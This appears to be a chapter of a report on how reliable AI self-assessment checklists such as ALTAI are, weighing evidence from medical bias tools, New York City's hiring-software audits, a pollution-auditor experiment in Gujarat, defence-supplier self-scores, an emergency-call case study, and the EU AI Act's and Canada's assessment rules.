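The best test of a self-assessment list's accuracy would be to compare its scores with how the assessed systems behave. No published study appears to have compared scores from ALTAI, or any other self-assessment list for AI, with measured behaviour or later incidents, so the validity of these lists is unproven.

An individual self-assessment cannot establish whether its own answers are accurate. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes software that estimates people's age from images of their teeth. Its developers assessed it with ALTAI, and the lowest of the seven scores was 3.66, for human agency and oversight. They responded by adding a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, and decided that five of the other requirements called for no changes. The scores could equally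 reflect a very good system or generous scoring by its developers.

Some people who design such lists claim less for them. Virginia Dignum, a member of the European expert group, helped write a shorter list of 15 questions, based on ALTAI, for a European catalogue of AI applications. *An abbreviated assessment list to support the Responsible Development and Use of AI* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021) says that the list does not fully measure a system's quality but "merely reflects the understanding and concern" of the organisation offering the system. This is a sensible reading of a self-assessment. Organisations with more understanding and concern may also build better systems, but researchers would have to test that too.

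Medical researchers have come closer to such a test. PROBAST is a list of 20 questions about how a clinical prediction model was developed, such as whether the study had enough patients and handled missing data properly. Reviewers use the answers to judge the risk of bias, which is the risk that the model looks better than it is. *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) examined whether models with a high risk of bias did worse on new patients.

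They measured how well a model separates patients who develop a condition from those who do not. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the researchers calculated the change relative to that baseline:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{new patients}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{original patients}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{original patients}} - 0.5}$$

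A fall in a model's c-statistic from 0.70 to 0.60 means it has lost half of its ability to tell patients apart, because 0.50 is no better than chance. Venema and colleagues applied a six-question version of PROBAST to 556 models for cardiovascular disease, using results from 1,147 tests on new patients. The median loss of this ability was 11.7% for models with a high risk of bias and 0.9% for those with a low risk. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, found a similar pattern when they applied the full list to 18 models for brain injuries. The median fell by 18% for models with a high risk of bias and rose by 8% for those with a low risk.

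A list of questions can therefore predict performance to some extent. But the reviewers rated 95% of the cardiovascular models as high-risk, so the comparison depends on only 28 tests of low-risk ones. The four low-risk models for brain injuries came from two publications. The two studies also share several authors, so they are not fully independent. The ratings are also a weak guide to how any single model will perform. In a quarter of the tests of high-risk cardiovascular models, performance on new patients improved by at least 2.6%.

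People also have trouble applying PROBAST consistently. Two reviewers independently applied the full list to 102 of the models and reached the same overall judgement for 90% of them, but kappa was only 0.33 because nearly all the models were rated high-risk. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which covered 139 reviews, found kappas between 0.04 and 0.26 for the list's main sections. Before rating the full set of models, Venema and colleagues clarified the scoring rules and had two people separately rate the first 40 models so that the team could discuss any differences.

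These results give only limited support to ALTAI. Reviewers used PROBAST to assess other researchers' models, and those who rated the first 102 did not know how the models had performed on new patients. The reviewers could look up most answers, such as the number of patients, in a published paper. The models also had a common measure of success, which does not exist for human oversight or societal well-being. If PROBAST is any guide, a self-assessment list is more likely to be accurate when it asks for specific facts and the evidence for them than when it asks whether a measure is adequate.

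Researchers could begin with a requirement that is easier to measure, such as fairness. They might ask 60 providers of hiring software to complete ALTAI's section on fairness, then run the same 5,000 CVs through each system and compare the selection rates for older and younger applicants. If the section is valid, systems with higher scores should show smaller unjustified differences between the two groups. The main obstacle would be getting providers to take part, because those with the least fair systems would have the strongest reason to refuse.

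## Whether outside audits reveal more than self-assessment

An outside auditor usually needs the provider's permission, as would researchers who wanted to run the same 5,000 CVs through 60 hiring systems. With permission, an auditor can examine the system itself instead of a description of it. How much this adds depends on the auditor's access. An auditor with "black-box" access can submit CVs and read the scores. One who can also inspect the model, its records and its separate safeguards may find out why a score is wrong. SecureBio, for example, could trace the fault it found in GPT-6.2 Astra to one layer of protection because OpenAI had supplied variants with different safeguards.

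An auditor also has no product to sell, which makes a favourable result more credible than a provider's own "yes". This advantage shrinks if the provider chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year.

Outside auditors can apply one test to many systems, or repeat each other's work, only if they follow the same procedure. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how practising auditors drew up fixed criteria for audits under a New York City law on hiring software. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law leaves much to each auditor, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

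### New York City's bias audits

That law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

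Auditors mainly compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward, and its impact ratio is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

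Even so, a published ratio is more informative than a "yes" to ALTAI's question about fairness metrics, because buyers can use it to compare providers. But the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. If the job-ranking system marks down older applicants, an audit that meets every legal requirement can still miss it.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. In 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had given it. Auditors must report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the ratios.

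Suppose that another 50 people of unknown sex applied for the job in the example, and 10 of them advanced. The published ratio would still be 0.80, but the true one could be very different:

| Who the 50 applicants were | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 150 | 0.67 |
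| All men | 60 of 150 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| The 10 who advanced were men, the other 40 women | 60 of 110 | 40 of 140 | 0.52 |

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group and none of them advanced, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that such an extreme case is unlikely. If these applicants instead had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure would fall to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many applicants with missing data advanced, which the law does not require.

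### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and the employer decides whether its use meets any of these conditions. Two companies could use the same ranking system, but only one might need an audit because its recruiters give the ranking more weight. When an employer has published no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it has no such software, has software the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this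 "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The compulsory outside audit therefore begins with a self-assessment, and it has the same weakness as the screening questions in the Human Brain Project's survey, where anyone who answered "no" did not have to report anything more.

Published audits may also be more favourable than unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the software in New York.

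Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a low published ratio could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. The evidence fits well with employers withholding bad results, but it does not prove that they do.

### The contents of 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 116 audits, which employers and software vendors had published in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits revealed differences between groups, since 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Few self-assessments would have given the public this information.

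It is much harder to tell whether the ratios describe what happens to real applicants. The law allows auditors to use artificial test data if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither result is evidence of how the software treats people.

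Real data can mislead too, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same software. Several large companies appeared to have posted results from the same analysis, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the results. A company that advances only the top 5% of applicants might therefore publish a ratio that mostly reflects companies that advance half of theirs.

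The prescribed measure causes a similar problem for software that scores applicants. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever threshold the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews 15 men and 5 women. The women's published ratio is 1.0, while their ratio for interviews is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33.

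Most of these practices comply with the law. They would matter less if readers treated the results with caution, but one vendor presented its audit as proof that its screening features were free of bias. The public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### Checking the auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

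A second account comes from DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits itself. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt say the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both accounts count potential violations, and several could involve one company, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. No one has established how many of the violations were real. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all 17.

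Still, two public bodies read the same documents and reached very different results, so outside checks can be as inconsistent as the four ALTAI assessments of the Norwegian recommender. The Comptroller said the results differed because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Job seekers also cannot complain about software they do not know about. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined a proposal to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

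The city has a similar difficulty with its own AI. The Comptroller also found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, and that some of its risk assessments are voluntary (City & State, August 2026).

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer hires and pays its own auditor. This arrangement is common in other fields, including ISO certification and checks of some products by "notified bodies" under EU law. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the arrangement changes.

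In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than a proper audit would have cost at most of them. Auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

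The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
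- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

At factories that paid their auditors directly, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at factories in the reform than at the others, so the improvement came from the new arrangement rather than from choosing better auditors. The factories in the reform then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at those that had polluted most.

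A modest number of repeat measurements can be a strong deterrent. If an auditor invents readings at ten factories, and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one visit is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. An AI system can be harder to recheck than a chimney, because the provider may have updated it since the audit. A similar reform would still suit Local Law 144. The law's impact ratios come from simple counts, which a second auditor could repeat if the first were required to keep the data. Employers could pay into a common fund, and the city could assign the auditors and have someone recalculate one result in five.

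### When outsiders repeat a self-assessment

Neither the New York audits nor the Gujarat experiment compares an organisation's own score with an outsider's score on the same scale. American defence suppliers provide some such comparisons, though for cybersecurity rather than AI. Suppliers that handle sensitive information score themselves against a federal security standard. A perfect score is 110, and suppliers lose points for each unmet requirement, so a score can be negative. The consultancy ITG says the Defense Department has little confidence in these scores because the suppliers produce them.

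According to Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, one supplier, LOGZONE, gave itself the full 110 points. Government assessors gave it −170. In June 2026 the company paid $507,144 to settle a case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (Crusius, 2023) describes five earlier fraud investigations. In all five, suppliers' statements about their own security were inaccurate.

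Investigators look for fraud where they already suspect it, so these cases cannot show how often suppliers exaggerate. PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting, reports a broader figure from John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which assesses suppliers. He said only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over the previous few years met the standard. But the agency may have chosen companies it was already concerned about, and some of the other 75% may have reported their shortcomings in their self-assessment scores.

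Suppliers also increasingly doubt their own scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* covers a survey in which self-assessed scores reached a record high. Only 65% of suppliers were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier.

The evidence shows that a self-assessment can be very wrong and that outsiders can discover this, but it does not show how large the average error is. It is most relevant to providers that show their ALTAI results to buyers, because defence suppliers also report their scores to a customer.

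### An outside team at an emergency call centre

Z-Inspection, a method that researchers began to develop in 2018, is more open-ended than security assessments or New York's bias audits, in which the assessors know in advance what they are looking for. A team of experts from different fields first checks its members for conflicts of interest and decides what to include in the assessment. The team then works out scenarios of how people use the system, and the experts describe possible problems in their own words. After that, they match these problems to the seven European requirements, check the claims made for the system and give recommendations. A team using ALTAI starts with the requirements, so it may overlook a problem that none of the questions covers.

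*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to software that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. About 30 people took part, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. They found that the software missed more cases when callers did not speak Danish, had a strong dialect or were not beside the patient. Callers did not know that software was analysing their words, and dispatchers received alerts without an explanation. Fewer than one in five alerts were correct, so dispatchers might get used to ignoring them.

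The team also noticed a conflict in the evidence. In an earlier study of recorded calls, the software had recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer of them. A randomised trial then tested whether the alerts helped. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared calls in which dispatchers saw the alert with calls in which the software hid it:

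| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so the alerts could still have a small benefit. Across all the calls it processed, the software recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 2.7% more ambulances.

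The software was therefore better than the dispatchers at noticing cardiac arrests but did not clearly help them. ALTAI includes a question about whether people might rely too much on a system. The Copenhagen dispatchers may have relied on the software too little, and a team using the checklist would have gone on to the next question once it had ruled out overreliance. Zicari and colleagues instead asked why the alerts had so little effect, and considered whether dispatchers distrusted them, had grown tired of false ones, or had helped to design a display that was too easy to ignore.

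The case is weaker evidence for outside audits than it first appears. Blomberg, who led the trial that produced the most important result, also co-wrote the Z-Inspection paper, and his team had commissioned the software. The assessment team heard about the difficulties with callers' languages and locations in a workshop with the people responsible for the system. Zicari and colleagues describe their work as both an independent assessment and a joint "self-assessment". Their results were preliminary, and they left checking claims for a later paper. The outsiders mainly contributed useful questions that connected facts insiders already knew. A well-chosen internal team might have done the same, but nobody tested that.

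Researchers have since used the method even earlier in a system's life. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), it helped the designers of a diabetes prediction tool reconsider their first decisions. At that stage, the outside experts act more as advisers than as auditors.

### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

The Copenhagen team excluded the software company from its discussions to avoid a conflict of interest and signed no confidentiality agreement with it. The experts were therefore free to publish, but they could not examine the model. They confirmed the trial's results from anonymised data but could not test the software on new calls. A confidentiality agreement might have given them access to the model but restricted what they could say about it.

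*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors often have limited access to data, and that the law does not always require anyone to publish their reports. If a report is unpublished, the public learns nothing from it and other auditors cannot check the method. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which auditors run any test they like through a secure connection without seeing the model's weights. This would protect the company's design and still allow a more thorough audit than black-box access.

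Outside testers and AI companies also need to settle who publishes the results. SecureBio described its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in its own report, while Apollo Research's findings on GPT-6 Astra appeared in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI included Apollo's warning about how little the results proved, but readers of a developer's document depend on the developer to include such warnings. A contract signed before testing could let the company remove details that would help an attacker and give the testers the right to publish everything else.

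Outside audits also cost far more than a questionnaire. If each of the 30 people in Copenhagen had spent only four days on the assessment, it would have taken 120 working days, ten times as many as six people spending two days each on ALTAI. An employer with 80 staff could hardly pay for that, and judging by the prices in Gujarat, a cheap audit may be worth little.

Even organisations that can pay may have trouble finding an auditor. The 44 reports from New York came from only 11 auditing organisations, three of which produced more than half. Even fewer people have the skills to audit the most advanced systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. It recommends that reviewers first practise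 on a small case that another team has already completed, then compare results. This would also give an early indication of whether two teams of reviewers agree.

Because there are so few auditors, a regulator could let 1,000 providers assess themselves and send auditors to 50 of them, chosen at random. Like the auditors in Gujarat, every provider would know that someone might check its answers. Because the choice was random, comparing the 50 providers' answers with the auditors' findings would also give a fair estimate of how much providers overrate their systems, which the figures on defence suppliers cannot give.

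## Whether a legal duty makes self-assessment more reliable

Legislators can change how providers assess themselves, even if they cannot send an auditor to each one. The law can set the questions, so that providers cannot skip the awkward ones. It can also require providers to keep the evidence behind their answers and show it to inspectors, and it can punish false statements. Providers still write the answers, but someone may later compare those answers with the providers' test reports.

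The effect depends heavily on the chance of an inspection. Suppose the provider of the job-ranking system has annual sales of €10 million, and testing and repairing the system properly would cost €40,000. Under the EU AI Act, a small company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, here €300,000. If $p$ is the chance that an inspector finds the breach, $F$ the fine and $C$ the cost of complying, the fine alone makes compliance the cheaper choice only when

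$$pF > C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{40{,}000}{300{,}000} \approx 0.13$$

If the fine is €300,000 and inspectors catch one offender in 100, the expected fine is €3,000. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which may cost more than any fine, and many companies obey the law without calculating the expected penalty. But a distant threat of punishment may have much less effect than the checks in Gujarat, where auditors knew that someone would repeat a fifth of their readings.

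### The amended Act and its dates

Nobody can measure the Act's effect on high-risk systems because the main rules for them do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Accounts differ on when the amendment was adopted because Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed the text on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

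The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when supporting measures such as standards were ready. The final text sets fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

If the ranking system is on sale before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not cover it until its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model, so an employer could buy an exempt system in 2029. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

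### From classification to registration

The provider must first decide whether its system is high-risk. Annex III includes software that analyses job applications or evaluates candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider can still claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that merely converts CVs to a common file format might qualify. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. A system that scores applicants from their CVs does this, so its provider should not be able to claim the exemption.

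Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies, so the provider has some control over the result. That control is limited because the intended purpose includes what the provider writes in its sales materials, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. A company that tells the authorities its software only organises files will have difficulty defending that description if its brochure promises to find the best candidates.

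Once the system counts as high-risk, the provider must produce evidence that an ALTAI team would not need. The table lists four of the main duties and gives examples of what an inspector might examine. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) summarises these duties in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Duty | What it involves for the ranking system | What an inspector could examine |
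|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and acts on them throughout the system's life. | Whether it considered employers that reject everyone outside the top ten |
| Data governance | It checks the training and test data for bias and takes steps to correct any it finds. | How many older applicants the test data contain |
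| Technical documentation | Before the sale, it describes the system's design, data and tests, and then keeps the file up to date. | Signed and dated test reports |
| Human oversight | It designs the system so that people can oversee it, and the employer assigns trained people with the authority to do so. | Whether a recruiter can reverse a rejection |

The documentation requirement matters most for reliability. A provider can answer ALTAI's question about fairness metrics without giving any results, but the Act requires the provider to include the test reports in its documentation and to keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

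The amendment also eases the conflict between privacy and fairness that the 2019 guidelines describe. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when other data would not suffice. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers. The holder must keep the data strictly secure, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. An employer may therefore use such data to check whether the ranking system disadvantages an ethnic minority, but Article 4a does not require it to.

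The provider then assesses its own compliance through the three checks in Annex VI, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release match the documentation. No outsider takes part, and the Act does not require the person checking to be independent of the team that built the system.

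If the provider is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance. It then attaches the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. For recruitment software, the public will be able to read the declaration and the instructions for use in the database, but not the technical file. The instructions should, where appropriate, give the system's performance for particular groups, so a careful buyer may learn more from them than from the marking.

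National market surveillance authorities can demand the file and order corrections. A small company that gives them false or misleading information risks a separate fine of up to 1% of its turnover. The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office similar powers over certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Its officials may enter premises, copy records and question staff.

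### When an outsider has to check

A notified body is an outside organisation designated by national authorities to assess products under EU law. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require one. Their providers may choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, and otherwise need a notified body. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough.

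For AI in regulated products, the law on the product determines the assessment procedure. Some of these laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps this option, but only for manufacturers that also apply standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Until these exist, manufacturers cannot use the option. The provider of the ranking system, by contrast, may assess its own system even if no such standards exist.

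The Commission may extend outside assessment to other sensitive areas, according to VDE, a German technical association that also tests and certifies products. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues criticise the reliance on product law because they think the resulting classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. A toy's mechanical dangers, for example, are a poor guide to what a chatbot inside it might tell a child. The critics work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises outside assessors, so they have a professional interest in the subject, but their objection is reasonable.

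### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Some deployers must carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It would apply to a city council that bought the ranking system and to a bank with a system for judging loan applicants, but not to an ordinary private employer, even if it used the council's software on ten times as many people.

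The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority. The Act therefore requires some organisations to take the step that ALTAI's web tool leaves out.

Most organisations subject to the duty will have little existing practice to build on. None of the providers and deployers that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems and business risks, and some also looked at bias.

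The amendment makes the task easier. Deployers may refer to or copy relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment, and the AI Office must develop a questionnaire, which may be an automated tool. But this also brings back the danger that staff will fill in a form without thinking about the council's own applicants. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the duty is only a minimum, so national authorities may demand closer scrutiny from public bodies. It finds no such freedom in the rules for providers, which are the same throughout the EU.

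### Nobody has defined "sufficient"

The Act requires test data to be "sufficiently representative", accuracy to be "appropriate" and remaining risks to be "acceptable". Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such words into criteria a provider can check. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the planned standards, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

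Two providers could each test their systems on 300 CVs, one with 15 applicants over 60 in its sample and the other with 100. If neither system made a mistake, the first result would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 18% for applicants over 60, and the second with about 3%. Both providers could sincerely declare their data sufficiently representative. An inspector who disagreed with the first provider would have no agreed figure to cite and would have to argue from the general wording of the law.

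Standards may not supply such figures either, because those on quality management, like ISO/IEC 42001, mainly cover procedures. But a standard could at least require providers to report the size of each group and the uncertainty of its result, which would let outsiders judge for themselves.

When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it attributed the delay to both the missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities and assessment bodies. Inspections cannot take place without working authorities.

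### Whether companies classify their systems consistently

All these duties depend on how the provider first classifies its system. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the classification criteria are often abstract and leave part of the judgement to the provider or deployer.

FRA's study is the best evidence of how this works in practice. It draws on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*. The systems included tools for ranking job applicants, assessing children's reading and predicting prisoners' behaviour. FRA expected that they could be high-risk, but many interviewees were unsure or disagreed, and people describing the same system sometimes classified it differently.

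Some gave reasons that have no basis in the Act. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data. Another said that protective measures had already ruled out any risks, although a system can be high-risk even with safeguards in place. Others argued that a person made the final decision, but an official who usually accepts the software's suggestion may contribute very little.

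FRA did not calculate a rate of agreement. It held the interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, when there was hardly any guidance, so answers may have improved since. The Commission had to publish its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* by February 2026, but they were still a draft that summer, with a consultation open until 23 July.

Better tools help to some extent. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees who used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems at a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched 11 of them do this and questioned them afterwards. Half of those who replied felt confident using the tool on their own. Several had misread the questions on banned practices because they considered how somebody might misuse their system rather than what it was for.

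The other 67 used the tool unobserved, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 had difficulty with the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment, which takes detailed knowledge of up to 20 laws. Users rated access to an expert as very helpful, but only six clicked on the contact details. Schnitzer and colleagues did not check whether the classifications were correct or whether two people would have reached the same one, so a confident user may still have been wrong.

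The term "safety component", which can decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, was one source of confusion. The amendment has since narrowed the definition to exclude, for example, functions that only add convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. That should settle some cases, though providers will still have to judge whether a failure would be dangerous.

Even specialists do not fully agree on how to read the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports that four people independently sorted the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three types. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69, which counts as substantial agreement. They agreed most about duties to document something and least where they had to judge whether a requirement pointed to a risk specific to AI. They were sorting legal requirements,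 not systems, and the paper warns that agreement among people with similar training does not prove that their interpretation is correct. But the pattern resembles the one for ALTAI, where assessors also have more trouble with judgements than with documents.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has had a compulsory self-assessment for longer. Since April 2020, federal bodies that introduce software to make or support administrative decisions have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. It has more than 100 questions about the project's risks and the measures to reduce them. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Systems on the third level also need approval from the head of the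 department, and those on the fourth need it from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

The score therefore has consequences, unlike ALTAI's. This gives staff a reason to take the questions seriously, but also a reason to favour answers that lower the risk score. If a department gets at least 80% of the available points for protective measures, the tool cuts its risk score by 15%. A system that scores 56% of the maximum for risk would be on the third level, which covers scores from 51% to 75% and requires a human decision. The reduction would bring it to about 48% and the second level, which has no such requirement. A department just short of the 80% threshold could get this reduction by giving one generous answer about a planned measure.

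Completion has also been patchy. In 2024 a register compiled by researchers at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while the public portal held fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools did not need one, because they were older or played no part in administrative decisions, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. As with New York's Local Law 144, outsiders could not tell which of the missing assessments were required. The number of assessments also does not indicate whether the published answers were right.

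### The burden on small firms

A small provider has to prepare much the same documentation as a large one but has less revenue to pay for it. A cost of €100,000 would be 5% of turnover for a company with sales of €2 million and 0.01% for one with sales of €1 billion. The law may therefore favour the companies that already dominate the market. The EU accepted part of this argument in the amendment, acknowledging that the burden was heavier than expected. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and a simpler quality management system.

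Some critics wanted much larger changes to the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo writes that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", which would mean they mainly gave the EU more time.

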